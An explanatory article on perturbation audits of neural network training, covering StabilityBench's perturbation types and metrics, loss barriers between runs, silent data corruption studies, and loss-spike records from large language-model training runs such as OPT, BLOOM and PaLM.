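# Perturbation Auditing of Neural Network Training

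## What is a perturbation audit of training?

A perturbation audit is an experiment in which a researcher disturbs a neural network's training run at a known time and by a known amount. The researcher leaves the learning algorithm unchanged and records whether training recovers or collapses.

Suppose an engineer is training a small language model for 50,000 steps. At step 15,000, she saves everything needed to continue the run and starts two copies from that save. One continues as planned. In the other, she multiplies the learning rate by ten for ten steps, or 0.02 per cent of the run, and then restores it. The learning rate controls how much the model's weights change at each step. Both copies then continue on the same data in the same order. The disturbed run has recovered if its performance drops and then returns to its earlier level, and has collapsed if its performance drops and stays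 down.

A perturbation audit is useful because a good final score doesn't show how close a training run came to failing. *Automatic Stability and Recovery for Neural Network Training* (Or, 2026, a company preprint without peer review) lists outlier batches of data, transient numerical errors and abrupt shifts in the data among the events that can ruin a run within a few steps. Engineers who wait for such events see them one at a time and have nothing to compare them with. By causing an event deliberately, they can choose its timing and size and compare the disturbed run with an undisturbed copy.

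The name dates from January 2026, when a preprint introduced StabilityBench, software that applies a fixed list of disturbances to training runs, including the tenfold, ten-step spike, and measures the response. The experiment itself is older. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) trace their version to work from 2020, in which Frankle, Fort and their respective co-authors copied partly trained networks and continued training the copies under different random conditions.

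### The parts of a training run

A neural network is a large function with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. At each step the software runs a batch of examples through the network and computes a loss, a single number for how wrong the outputs were. It then computes the gradient, which gives for every weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little. The optimizer moves each weight the opposite way. In its plainest form, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the rule is:

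new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient

Developers usually train language models with an optimizer that stores information about past gradients. Adam, for example, keeps two running averages for every weight, one of the gradient and one of its square, and sets each update by dividing the first average by the square root of the second. These averages, called the optimizer state, can prolong a disturbance after its cause has gone. If gradients are 300 times too large for ten steps, their squares are 90,000 times too large, and under common settings the average of the squares takes hundreds of steps or more to come back down. Until it does, Adam changes the weights too little. For this reason, Or insists that anyone who rolls back a run must restore the optimizer state along with the weights.

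A checkpoint is a saved file that holds both, along with the run's position in the data. The seed is the number that fixes a run's random choices, such as the initial weights and the order of the examples. With a checkpoint and a seed, an auditor can make a control run, which is a copy with the same seed and data order but no perturbation. Without matched seeds, the perturbed run and the control would diverge anyway, and the auditor could not tell how much of the difference came from the perturbation.

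How well this works depends on the kind of training. In language-model pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in text collected beforehand, so a disturbed copy still receives the same next batch as its control. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment, for instance by moving the joints of a simulated robot, and receives a reward based on what happens. The agent chooses its actions using a rule called the policy, and these actions generate its training data. If a disturbance damages the policy, the agent collects different experience and trains on it, so the two copies no longer share a data stream even if they share a seed.

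Three RL algorithms recur in the audits:

- PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, collects fresh experience, makes several passes of updates over it, and clips the objective to discourage large changes of policy.
- SAC, the subject of Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, reuses stored experience and trains the policy to earn reward while acting as randomly as possible.
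- TD3, from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018), trains two critics (networks that estimate future reward), takes the lower of their estimates as its target, and updates the policy less often than the critics.

PPO discards its experience after a few passes, but SAC keeps a large store of it. This matters for an audit because the data a disturbed SAC agent collects can still be used in updates long after the disturbance ends.

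### The formal picture

StabilityBench's developers describe training as a dynamical system, that is, a state and a rule for getting from one state to the next. The state at step t is

Xₜ = (θₜ, ξₜ)

where θₜ stands for the weights and ξₜ for everything else the run carries along: the optimizer state, the stored experience in RL, running statistics inside the network. An update rule T produces the next state from this one and from the data Dₜ available at that step:

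Xₜ₊₁ = T(Xₜ; Dₜ)

The sequence of states is the training trajectory. A perturbation p replaces the state Xₛ with another state X′ₛ once, at a chosen step s. T then continues from X′ₛ, unchanged. The developers count a trajectory as stable if performance returns to its earlier level within a bounded number of steps, and as collapsing if it does not. The protocol specifies how many steps to allow and how close to the earlier level counts as a return.

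A perturbation audit is a bit like pushing a pendulum, letting go, and then measuring how it moves on its own. Because T is the same in the disturbed run and the control, an auditor can attribute the later difference between them to the one replaced state and how T handles it.

An auditor can interfere at three places in the equation, but the definition of p allows for only one of them. She can change X, for example by adding noise to the weights or to Adam's averages. She can change D by corrupting the text or blurring what the agent observes. She can also intervene within T by altering the gradient before it updates the weights. StabilityBench's standard list includes all of these, so the formal definition is narrower than the practice.

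### Four kinds of perturbation

The developers sort perturbations by the part of training they hit. The examples below come from their protocol and its accompanying descriptions.

| Kind | What it disturbs | Example in RL | Example in language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimization | The update step and the optimizer state | Learning rate ×10 for ten steps | Random noise added to the optimizer's momentum (its average gradient) |
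| Data or environment | What the network receives | Noise on the agent's observations | 5 per cent of tokens masked at random |
| Parameters | The weights | Reset of a critic | One randomly chosen layer set back to fresh random values |
| Learning signal | Reward, objective or gradient | Noise added to the reward | Gradient signs inverted at random, at a rate of 10 per cent |

This is a useful checklist, but its categories overlap, most of all for perturbations of the gradient. The developers file the protocol's random gradient rescaling under optimization and its gradient sign flips under learning signal. Yet both multiply the gradient before the optimizer receives it, the first by a random number between 0.8 and 1.2 and the second by −1. They therefore belong in the same category, which could be learning signal, if that includes the gradient, or optimization, which the developers describe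 as covering errors in the gradient estimate.

The split can be defended as one between changes to the size of weight updates and changes to their direction, though the developers don't define the categories that way. Rescaling by 20 per cent changes how far the weights move but leaves every direction right, whereas a flipped sign moves a weight the wrong way. The developers probably had this difference in mind.

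Perturbations of the weights and of the data can overlap too. Kwok and colleagues perturb the weights in two ways. One adds random noise, scaled like the network's initial weights. The other, their "batch perturbation", computes a gradient on a random batch of training examples and adds a scaled version of it to the weights. They note that, ignoring momentum, this amounts to an extra training step of adjustable size. The batch perturbation is therefore applied to the weights but resembles a perturbation of the data and the optimizer.

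Uncertainty about a perturbation's category does not invalidate an experiment, since the auditor knows what she changed. It does weaken general claims such as "this algorithm tolerates optimization perturbations but not learning-signal ones", because reclassifying a single test can change them. It is therefore safer to attach a result to the exact perturbation than to its category. StabilityBench presents the classification scheme as a minimal working division and does not claim that it covers every source of instability.

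### Does the learning algorithm stay the same?

An audit differs from other interventions in training because it leaves the learning algorithm unchanged. Some perturbations clearly meet this condition. For example, Kwok and colleagues train a network to step t, make two copies, add noise of a chosen size to the weights of one, and train both to the end with identical batches and identical random choices. They then measure how far apart the copies end up. The same learning algorithm trains both copies at every step, and the noise is added only once.

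In the 2020 experiments that they built on, the copies instead started out identical, then received different batch orders and different random alterations of the images from step t onwards. This is closer to training the same network twice, but the disturbance never stops. Experimenters also can't make it much smaller or larger than the ordinary randomness of training, whereas a single pulse can be as small as a change to one weight.

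The learning-rate spike is harder to classify. The learning rate is a constant in the SGD rule, so multiplying it by ten for ten steps changes T for those steps. By contrast, Or counts learning-rate schedules as part of the optimizer state, which makes the spike one change of state and setting the rate back a second. Either way, the spike is not the single replacement of X that the formal definition requires.

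In practice this hardly matters as long as the spike is short, because the original rule governs every step after the tenth, which is when the auditor looks for recovery. It is therefore important whether a perturbation is brief, lasting a few steps, or sustained, staying on or recurring. After a brief one, the auditor can check whether the run gets back to where it was, but under a sustained one she can only assess how well training proceeds while the disturbance lasts. StabilityBench reports both kinds of test, including RL runs with persistent noise on the agent's actions, and their results should be counted separately.

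Whether label smoothing is a disturbance or a different training method depends on how long it is applied. In ordinary pretraining, the target gives probability 1 to the token that comes next. With smoothing of strength 0.2, the target keeps 0.8 on that token and spreads the remaining 0.2 evenly over the whole vocabulary. This changes the objective so that it penalizes a model for putting all its probability on the right token. Ten steps of smoothing would disturb a run, but smoothing for the rest of the run is a common training method that many engineers choose deliberately. StabilityBench's protocol lists label smoothing as a perturbation of the objective and specifies its strength but not its duration.

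The most awkward case is an older paper, *Noise Injection as a Probe of Deep Learning Dynamics* (Levi, Bloch and colleagues, 2022), which attaches an extra node to a network. The node outputs random numbers and connects to one of the layers through new weights, which train along with all the others. The paper describes the method as working "without changing the optimization algorithm", and StabilityBench's developers used nearly the same phrase four years later. The paper reports four regimes, depending on the strength of the noise.

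Their simplest model shows why. It has one noise weight v and one later weight w that the noise passes through. When the noise dominates, each training step multiplies v by about 1 − ηw²σ² and w by about 1 − ηv²σ², where η is the learning rate and σ is the strength of the noise.

- Very weak noise has no effect on average. The noise weight wanders at random and ordinary learning goes on (the "decoupled" phase).
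- With somewhat stronger noise, ηw²σ² is still well below 2. The factor on v then lies between −1 and 1, so v shrinks and the noise fades out of the network ("decay").
- Once ηw²σ² passes 2, v grows at every step and the loss shoots up. But w can shrink fast enough in the meantime to bring ηw²σ² back under 2, after which v shrinks as well and learning resumes ("catapult").
- If both factors start beyond the limit, both weights grow without bound and training fails ("divergent").

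Levi and colleagues saw the same four phases in a small network trained on images of clothing, with the boundaries in somewhat different places. The catapult phase is the kind of recovery an auditor cares about, and it is a rare case in which recovery has a known mechanism and threshold.

Training with noise nodes is better described as a close relative of a perturbation audit, with better theory than most. The optimizer is still plain SGD, but the network has weights that the original lacked, so the disturbed run and its control have states of different sizes. The noise also stays on from the first step to the last. A workable test for an audit is whether the auditor could restore the original code at a named step and continue training. She can do so immediately after a weight pulse, after the ten steps of a learning-rate spike, or whenever she switches off label smoothing. With noise nodes,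 she would first have to remove the added nodes and their weights from the network.

### Robust training and tests of finished models

The same group also used these nodes for robust training, which changes the training method so that the model, or the run, will survive disturbance. In *Noise Injection Node Regularization for Robust Learning* (2022), Levi, Bloch and colleagues made the noise strong enough to dominate the start of training, and the resulting networks kept more of their accuracy when the test images contained random noise. The largest gains came close to the noise level at which training breaks down and accuracy falls to that of guessing. An auditor wants to find that level, whereas Levi and colleagues set the noise just below it and left it on because they wanted the network this produced.

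Or's experiment multiplied gradients by 300 for ten steps, starting at step 120 of a 250-step run, and repeated this over 20 seeds on an image classifier and a small text model. Some runs used only the AdamW optimizer (a variant of Adam). Others added a controller that checks every proposed update against the loss on 16 held-out examples and returns to the last accepted state if that loss jumps. The runs without the controller are in effect a small audit of AdamW, while the others test the controller. As Or stresses, the controller's code sits outside the optimizer and leaves its update rule unchanged. Formally, though, a procedure that can refuse an update is a different T from one that cannot, so a recovery under the controller is not evidence about AdamW's own stability.

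A test of a finished model differs from an audit because no training follows the perturbation. Such a test may hold the network's weights fixed and alter its inputs, for example with random corruption, a new kind of data, or changes computed to cause a wrong answer. Even small changes can ruin the network's predictions, but without further updates it has no chance to recover. Similarly, adding noise to a finished model's weights shows only how much accuracy is lost, while adding it partway through training also shows whether the remaining steps restore that accuracy.

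## How is an audit run, and what counts as recovery or collapse?

An audit needs a procedure that isolates the effect of the perturbation and a rule for judging the outcome. For the procedure, a good model is the spawn-and-perturb experiment of Kwok and colleagues, which has five steps:

1. Choose starting weights θ₀, either fresh random values or those of a network already trained on another task.
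2. Train it to step t, which gives weights θₜ.
3. Make two copies and perturb one of them: θ′ₜ = θₜ + σε, where ε sets the direction of the perturbation and σ its size.
4. Train both copies to the final step T with identical batches and random choices.
5. Compare the two finished networks.

Step 4 takes the most care. Two runs with the same seed can still diverge, because a GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which changes the rounding. Kwok and colleagues therefore made all computation deterministic and confirmed that two unperturbed copies finished identical. They needed this to test their smallest perturbation, a change to a single weight, which is well below the noise the hardware would otherwise have added.

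### Choosing the time, size, direction and duration

Zhang, Yao and colleagues introduced StabilityBench in the 2026 preprint *Training instability in deep learning follows low-dimensional dynamical principles*. They normally perturb a run after 20 to 40 per cent of training. They also tried times from 10 to 90 per cent, and perturbations at 30 to 50 per cent separated stable from unstable algorithms most clearly.

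Comparisons between early and late perturbations can mislead because a run disturbed late has fewer steps left in which to recover. In StabilityBench's language-model runs, the learning rate also falls towards the end, so each remaining step can repair less. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) faced a similar problem in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, where they copied networks at different points in training and gave the copies different batch orders. Copies made later ended up more alike, perhaps only because they had less time to diverge. To check this, the researchers repeated the experiment on two image classifiers, training every pair for a full-length run after copying and restarting the learning-rate schedule. The results did not change. Zhang and colleagues describe no such check for their late perturbations.

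The size of a perturbation needs a common scale, because the same noise can be trivial for one network and severe for another. Engineers often draw a layer's initial weights from a normal distribution with variance 2/n, where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 200 inputs the weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, and with 5,000 inputs they have one of 0.02. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 is therefore a tenth of a typical weight in the first case and half of one in the second. Kwok and colleagues remove this difference by rescaling every perturbation:

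ε = (ε̂ / ‖ε̂‖) × √Var(θ₀)

Here ε̂ is the raw perturbation, ‖ε̂‖ is its length as a vector, and Var(θ₀) is the total variance of the perturbed weights at initialization. After rescaling, a perturbation with σ = 0.01 is about 1 per cent as large as the network's initial weights, whatever the architecture. The scale depends on the initial weights even when the perturbation comes much later in training. If the weights have doubled in size by then, the same perturbation is half a per cent of their current size.

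A network may tolerate a push in one direction but not an equally large push in another. Kwok and colleagues' batch perturbation follows the gradient on a random batch, so it tests directions that training is likely to take. Their Gaussian noise covers a much broader range of directions. Batch perturbation would therefore be more useful for auditing the effect of an odd batch of data, and Gaussian noise for auditing the effect of general damage to the weights.

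A perturbation's duration can affect its severity as much as its size does, so an audit's description is incomplete without the perturbation's first and last steps. Inverting a tenth of the gradient signs for one step does little, but doing so for thousands of steps weakens the learning signal throughout.

### StabilityBench's design and standard doses

StabilityBench is meant to apply the same perturbations to very different kinds of training. Its developers divide the software into four layers:

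- The task layer sets what the network learns and how to score it. The RL tasks use simulated robots, and the score is the total reward over an episode of 1,000 actions. The language task is next-token prediction, and the score is perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts text held back from training.
- The learner layer holds the network and its training algorithm. For the robots this is PPO, SAC, TD3 or TRPO, an older relative of PPO that puts an explicit limit on each change of policy. The language models are versions of GPT-2 with 124, 355 and 774 million weights, and AdamW trains them.
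- The perturbation layer introduces the disturbance.
- The measurement layer turns the logged performance, gradients and optimizer statistics into stability metrics.

A program called AuditRunner connects the layers. It starts the training run, applies the perturbation on schedule and saves the logs and checkpoints. The user specifies only what to perturb, how strongly and when, and the software handles the implementation for each learner. The same request for a learning-rate spike therefore works for a PPO agent and a language model without new code.

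The standard doses are as follows. N(0, x) stands for random noise from a normal distribution with mean 0.

| Perturbation | Used in | Dose |
|---|---|---|
| Learning-rate spike | Both | ×10 for 10 steps, at 30 per cent of training |
| Noise on the optimizer's momentum | Both | N(0, 0.1) |
| Random rescaling of the gradient | Both | ±20 per cent |
| Noise on observations | RL | N(0, 0.1) |
| Noise on actions | RL | N(0, 0.05) |
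| Random masking of tokens | Language models | 5 per cent |
| Noise on the weights | Both | N(0, 0.01) |
| Reset of a layer to random values | Both | 1 layer |
| Noise on the reward | RL | N(0, 0.5) |
| Inverted gradient signs | Language models | 10 per cent |
| Label smoothing | Language models | Strength 0.2 |

A fixed list makes audits easier to compare, but this one is not fully specified. It gives a duration only for the learning-rate spike. For the noise doses, the protocol does not specify whether the second number in N(0, 0.01) is a variance or a standard deviation. If it is a variance, the standard deviation of the noise on every weight is 0.1, ten times what it would be under the other reading.

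Most of the noise doses are also absolute amounts, so their effect depends on the scale of what they perturb, a problem Kwok and colleagues avoid by rescaling. Reward noise of 0.5 swamps a reward of 0.1 per action but hardly affects a reward of 50. The learning-rate spike transfers better between systems because it multiplies the learner's existing rate.

In RL, "ten steps" could mean ten environment steps, each of them one action by the agent, or ten updates of the weights. StabilityBench gives the length of its RL runs in environment steps (1 to 3 million) and of its language-model runs in updates (50,000 to 150,000). A spike lasting ten environment steps could begin and end while PPO is still collecting experience and so affect no updates, whereas a spike lasting ten updates is a real shock to training. To repeat the test, an auditor needs to know which unit the developers used.

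### The metrics

Let J(t) be the run's performance at step t, with higher values better. In RL, J is the return, meaning the total reward in an episode, and for a language model it can be the loss with its sign reversed. J₀ is the level of performance before the perturbation and s₀ is its standard deviation. Finally, h(t) is the meta-state, a short list of numbers that a separate model learns to produce as a summary of the run's logged measurements. Zhang and colleagues give formulas for five metrics:

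| Metric | Formula | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Collapse time | First step t with J(t) < J₀ − 2s₀, if J then stays below that line for 100 steps | When performance fell and stayed down |
| Instability index | (1/50) Σ (J(i) − J̄)², summed over the last 50 steps, where J̄ is their average | How much performance fluctuates |
| Divergence probability | Share of seeds whose collapse time is less than half the maximum run length | How often a run fails early |
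| Recovery rate | (J_end − J_min) / (J₀ − J_min) | How much of the lost performance came back |
| Meta-state deviation | Largest ‖h(t) − h(tₛ)‖ in the 500 steps after a perturbation at step tₛ | How far the summary of the run moved |

The instability index is an ordinary variance. A run that has collapsed to a return of zero and stays there has an index of zero, and so does a run that holds a constant high return. The index is therefore useful only alongside the performance curve.

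The divergence probability depends on when the perturbation happens, because only collapses that start in the first half of a run count towards it. If the perturbation comes at 30 per cent of the run, a collapse must start within the next 20 per cent to count. If it comes at 60 per cent, no collapse it causes can count, so the divergence probability will be zero however fragile the run is. Its values are therefore comparable only between runs perturbed at the same point.

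The meta-state deviation measures how far the meta-state moves from where it was at the moment of the perturbation. An undisturbed run also moves over 500 steps because it is learning, so the deviation needs to be compared with a control value. The deviation is also a maximum, so it does not show whether the meta-state later returned.

The preprint also reports two metrics without giving formulas for them. Recovery time is the number of steps until performance returns to its earlier range. The "spike intensity profile" measures the strength of short-term instability after the perturbation. Anyone reproducing these metrics would have to choose their own range and measure of intensity.

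### A run that collapses and recovers

Collapse time and recovery rate can give opposite impressions of the same run. Suppose an RL agent averages a return of 3,000 before the perturbation, with a standard deviation of 200. The collapse threshold is 3,000 − 2 × 200 = 2,600. After the perturbation, the return falls to 1,200, stays below 2,600 for 150 steps, and then climbs to 2,700 by the end of the run.

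Since 150 steps is more than 100, the run has collapsed. Its recovery rate is

(2,700 − 1,200) / (3,000 − 1,200) = 1,500 / 1,800 ≈ 0.83

The agent regained 83 per cent of what it lost and finished above the threshold, but the run still counts as a collapse in the audit. StabilityBench defines the recovery rate only for runs that "do not fully collapse", and it doesn't define a full collapse. If the 100-step rule is the test for full collapse, this run has no recovery rate. If full collapse means something worse, the run has both a collapse time and a high recovery rate.

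The developers describe collapse time as the moment of "irreversible" failure, but the example shows why that word is too strong. Their rule establishes only that performance stayed low for 100 steps, and no finite test can show that it would never recover. A hundred steps is also a short wait. It is at most 0.2 per cent of one of their language-model runs and, if the steps in RL are single actions, a tenth of one scoring episode. Reporting that a run "did not recover within 100 steps" is accurate and lets readers judge whether the wait was long enough.

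The threshold also depends on which part of the run counts as "before", which the protocol doesn't specify. Suppose the agent's return had climbed steadily from 2,000 to 3,000 and the auditor averaged over the whole climb. The mean would be 2,500, the standard deviation about 290, and the threshold about 1,920 instead of 2,600. If the agent needed only 60 steps to get back above 1,920, the same run would no longer count as a collapse.

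A deeper fall can raise the recovery rate, even when final performance is the same. If the agent's return had dropped only to 2,400 before ending at the same 2,700, the recovery rate would be 300 / 600 = 0.5, which is a worse score even though the agent lost less. The rate can also exceed 1, because an agent that recovers early may keep learning and finish well above its old level. An audit should therefore report the lowest and final performance along with the ratio.

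StabilityBench's lead author uses a different scale in another paper. Zhang, Su and Li (2026), in *Meta-Cognitive Reinforcement Learning with Self-Doubt and Recovery*, started from 23 checkpoints of a PPO agent. At each one they randomly reversed the sign of the advantage, which is PPO's estimate of how much better an action turned out than expected. They then stopped the disturbance and let training continue. They graded each collapse by its depth:

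collapse ratio = (highest return before − lowest return during) / highest return before

A ratio below 0.3 is mild, 0.3 to 0.5 is moderate, and 0.5 or more is severe. The invented run above is severe on this scale, since even if its highest earlier return were 3,000, the ratio would be 0.6. In this paper, a collapse is "irreversible" if the run does not recover before the experiment ends. This allows more time for recovery than 100 steps, but the label still depends on when the experimenters stopped.

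The mild category is doubtful without an undisturbed control. The ratio compares the best return before the perturbation with the worst return during it, so noise alone can produce an apparent drop. An undisturbed agent whose return varied between 2,600 and 3,400 could score 800 / 3,400, or about 0.24, and be classified as a mild collapse.

### Measuring against the control

All of these metrics compare a run with its own earlier performance, but a control is a better baseline because performance normally changes during training. If the invented agent's control had also fallen to 2,700 by the end, the perturbation would have had no lasting effect on the return. If the control had risen to 4,000, an agent that recovered to exactly 3,000 would have a perfect recovery rate but still be 25% below the control.

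Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*, use such a baseline to study silent data corruption, in which a hardware error changes a computed value without raising an alarm. They flip bits in a language model's computations, then subtract the loss of a clean run from the loss of the disturbed run at the same step. This gives two measures:

- maximum deviation: the largest value of L_fault(t) − L_clean(t) from the first faulty step onwards
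- final deviation: L_fault(T) − L_clean(T), the difference at the last step

They train several clean runs, which, unlike those of Kwok and colleagues, do not match exactly. They record the largest difference between any two clean runs, both at the end of training and at any step. Then they divide each of the disturbed run's deviations by the corresponding difference. A result above 1 means the disturbed run deviated more than any two clean runs differed from each other.

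For one model with 135 million weights, the clean runs differed by at most 0.0005 at the end but by up to 0.009 at some earlier step, so the two deviations need separate baselines. A weakness of this method is that adding clean runs adds pairs, which makes a large difference more likely. An audit that uses it should therefore report how many clean runs it had.

The two deviations can rank perturbations in opposite orders. In Xia and colleagues' experiments, some errors caused a large jump in loss that gradually faded. Errors in the queries and keys, the quantities that determine which earlier tokens a language model draws on, caused only a modest jump but left the largest difference at the end. An auditor who recorded only the size of the jump would have misidentified the most harmful errors.

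### Did both runs reach the same solution?

Two networks can perform equally well with different weights. The simplest measure of the difference is the distance ‖θ − θ′‖ between their weights, the square root of the summed squared differences. This distance is hard to interpret alone, because the loss may be low everywhere between two distant networks, as on the floor of a wide valley.

The loss barrier tests for this directly. An auditor mixes the weights of the two networks in different proportions and computes the loss ℓ of each mixture:

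barrier = the maximum, over α between 0 and 1, of ℓ(αθ + (1 − α)θ′) − αℓ(θ) − (1 − α)ℓ(θ′)

Suppose the control finishes with a loss of 0.10 and the disturbed network with 0.14, and a network with the average of their weights has a loss of 0.92. At this midpoint the weighted average of the two losses is 0.12, so the mixture's loss is 0.80 higher. If no other mixture exceeds its own weighted average by more, the barrier is 0.80. Both networks work well but their average works badly, so they are in separate valleys. If the barrier is near zero, the auditor can treat them as the same solution even if their weights differ. Kwok and colleagues compute the loss at 11 evenly spaced values of α, including the two endpoints.

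Frankle and colleagues used a slightly different formula. They measured the error rate instead of the loss, subtracted the plain average of the two endpoints, and treated a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. This cut-off is a convention that allows for noise, but it gives "the same solution" a testable meaning.

When both networks perform about equally, the plain and weighted averages give nearly the same barrier, but in an audit one network may have collapsed. If the endpoint losses are 0.10 and 2.00, the plain average is 1.05, which is 0.95 below the collapsed network's loss. Using the plain average would therefore give a barrier of 0.95 even if the loss rose in a straight line from one network to the other. The weighted average gives a barrier of zero in that case, so it is the better choice for audits.

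A barrier can also appear between two networks that compute the same function. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, rearranges the weights without changing the network's output. Kwok and colleagues therefore look for a reordering of neurons that brings the two networks' weights closer together, then measure the barrier again. Their search may miss the best reordering, so the new figure is only an upper limit on the barrier that would remain with the best one.

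They also compare what the networks compute internally. Angular CKA uses the outputs of a late layer for 1,000 examples to measure how closely the two networks match in which examples they represent as similar. It runs from 0 for perfectly similar representations to π/2 for dissimilar ones. It can detect differences that the barrier misses, since networks with no barrier between them may still process individual examples differently.

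### Three meanings of recovery

A run can recover in performance, in the solution it reaches, or in its internal state. StabilityBench's collapse time and recovery rate describe only performance, which is the easiest of the three to measure and is what matters to an engineer who wants a usable model.

Good performance after a perturbation doesn't show that the run reached the solution it would have reached without it. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained identical language models on pairs of machines, one healthy and one with real hardware faults. The software was deterministic, so any difference came from the faults. During pretraining the losses stayed similar, but the weights could drift apart. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models were converging to different optima. Drift alone is weak evidence for this conclusion, because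 Kwok and colleagues found pairs of fine-tuned networks with clearly different weights and no barrier between them. Still, the drift Ma and colleagues observed is good evidence that an auditor can't infer matching networks from matching loss curves. *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, 2026) similarly distinguishes short spikes in the loss from persistent divergence of the weights.

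Recovery of the internal state is the strictest of the three. It requires the weights, the optimizer state and everything else the run carries forward to match the control at the same step. In a deterministic run on the same data, every later step will then match too, as will the final performance and solution. But a run can regain its performance while its weights or its optimizer's averages remain far from the control's.

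In Or's experiment with amplified gradients, the loss in the image-classifier runs without a controller came down slowly after the disturbance, but the overall size of the weights stayed above normal until the runs ended about 120 steps later. The weights might have returned to their usual size if the runs had continued. A single number like this can show that the state has not returned, but it can't confirm that it has, because two networks with the same overall weight size can differ in every weight.

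This distinction helps explain an apparent conflict over timing. Zhang and colleagues report that runs often recovered from perturbations in the first 10 to 30 per cent of training, while perturbations at 70 to 90 per cent frequently caused what they class as irreversible collapse. Kwok and colleagues found that the earliest perturbations had the most lasting effect. Zhang and colleagues used StabilityBench, which tracks performance, whereas Kwok and colleagues tested whether two runs reached the same solution. A network perturbed early may lose its original solution but still have most of the run left to find another that performs just as well. This difference in measurement could produce the conflict by itself, though the experiments also used different networks and perturbations.

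## How does an audit differ from studying failures after they happen?

Most evidence about failing runs comes from runs that nobody disturbed on purpose. Engineers see the loss jump, restart from a checkpoint and write down what they did. Zhang and colleagues contrast StabilityBench with this "post hoc failure analysis", because an auditor knows what she changed, while an engineer with a failed run has to work out what went wrong. The contrast is sound, but failure records cover far larger models than StabilityBench and include faults missing from its list of perturbations.

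### Three records from 2022

Meta trained OPT-175B, a language model with 175 billion weights, on 992 GPUs. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes the run. Meta also released the engineers' logbook, which is 114 pages long according to a forum post, *Facebook Research's Metaseq Lab Notebook*. Over two months, hardware failures contributed to at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones. The loss also diverged repeatedly, and training recovered after the engineers lowered the learning rate and restarted from an earlier checkpoint.

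The run used FP16, a 16-bit number format in which very small gradients round to zero. To prevent this, the software multiplies the loss by a scaling factor, which it cuts whenever a number grows too large for the format. The engineers noticed that divergence tended to coincide with the factor falling to zero and with a jump in the outputs of the last layer. They tried resetting the factor, which rescued only some of the diverged runs. They also tried plain SGD in place of AdamW, but progress soon stalled and they switched back.

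BLOOM, a multilingual model with 176 billion weights, trained with much less trouble. *BLOOM* (2022) reports one or two GPU failures a week and a single loss spike, from which the model quickly recovered. But the engineers had already spent months on a model with 104 billion weights whose loss kept diverging. Hugging Face's *The Technology Behind BLOOM Training* attributes this mainly to the FP16 number format. The largest number that FP16 can hold is about 65,500, so it can't hold the result of multiplying 300 by 300. For BLOOM, the engineers switched to BF16, which has a far wider range but less precision.

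But they changed other things at the same time. According to *Understanding Training Loss Patterns*, an engineering guide written from inside the project, they also used much cleaner data and put a normalization step after the layer that turns tokens into vectors. Any or all of these changes could have made the difference.

The training loss of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, spiked roughly 20 times. According to the summary in *COPUS* (2026), a paper on choosing batch sizes during training, the engineers went back to a checkpoint about 100 steps before a spike and skipped the batch that triggered it. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) notes that the spikes occurred despite gradient clipping, which scales down any gradient larger than a set limit.

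### The attempts that a loss curve hides

The loss curve of a finished model can hide most of a run's trouble, because it omits the stretches of training that engineers abandoned when they restarted. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, is unusually open about these. The team trained six language models, the largest with 375 billion weights, and counted spikes on the abandoned stretches too. They score each step by

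z = (loss − m) / (1.4826 × MAD)

where m is the median of the recent losses and MAD is the median distance of those losses from m. The factor 1.4826 makes the result comparable to a number of standard deviations. A spike begins when z passes 5 and ends once z has stayed below 2 for three steps.

In the first 210,000 steps of the largest model's training, the team counted 83 spikes on the history that led to the final model and 184 on abandoned stretches, so the final curve omits more than two thirds of them. In the remaining 240,000 steps, the counts were 71 and 38.

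Restarts also cut off the evidence about recovery. Starting at step 84,114, the loss climbed from about 0.9 to 5.4. It stayed above 2 for 151 steps and was still high when the abandoned stretch ended, 433 steps after the spike began, so nobody knows whether the original run would have recovered by itself. Training resumed from step 82,001 and passed the same point normally.

BLOOM's engineers did not intervene in their one loss spike, and the loss took 200 steps to come back down. Under StabilityBench's 100-step rule, that spike could have counted as an irreversible collapse, depending on how high the loss stayed during those steps.

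### What a failure record lacks

OPT's engineers changed both the learning rate and the checkpoint when they restarted, and either change could have rescued the run. To find out which, they would have needed a control run restarted from the same checkpoint at the old learning rate. K2-Horizon's largest model got past some of its spikes after a deeper rollback alone, so OPT may not always have needed the lower rate.

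The compute required is an obvious reason for leaving out the control. BLOOM's training took about a million GPU-hours, roughly forty times as much as all 4,400 runs behind StabilityBench combined. But a control for a single spike only has to run a little past the spike, which may take a few hundred steps.

A failure record also doesn't establish what caused the failure. In OPT's case, the fall in the scaling factor could have caused the divergence or resulted from it. *BioMatrix* (2026), which describes a model trained on text and on biological sequences and structures, examined the effects of its spikes more carefully than most. It compared checkpoints from before and after each prominent spike on held-out data and found no meaningful damage. But it could only suggest that the spikes "most likely" came from occasional batches with large gradients. That is plausible, though a fragile optimizer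 state could have produced the same curves.

Even when engineers know what caused a failure, they rarely know how large the disturbance was. The K2 Team's z measures how strongly a run responded. In the first phase, the median spike on the final history peaked at a z of about 17 and the largest at about 950. The larger response could have come from a bigger disturbance or from a more fragile model. An auditor can tell these apart by applying a disturbance of the same size at several checkpoints and comparing the responses.

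Studying only failures leaves out the runs or steps that had the same disturbance but did not fail, and this is the easiest gap to overlook. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), which describes the OLMo 2 family of open language models, reports that batches where training spiked often contained long repeated sequences of tokens, but that the same sequences also appeared in batches that caused no spike.

Suppose that 80 of 100 spiking batches contain a repeated sequence. That is a strong warning if only 1 per cent of other batches contain one, but no guide to the risk if 80 per cent do. An engineer who inspects only the spikes can't distinguish these cases. OLMo 2's developers tested the effect of these sequences by leaving them out of the loss, and gradient spikes became rarer but did not stop.

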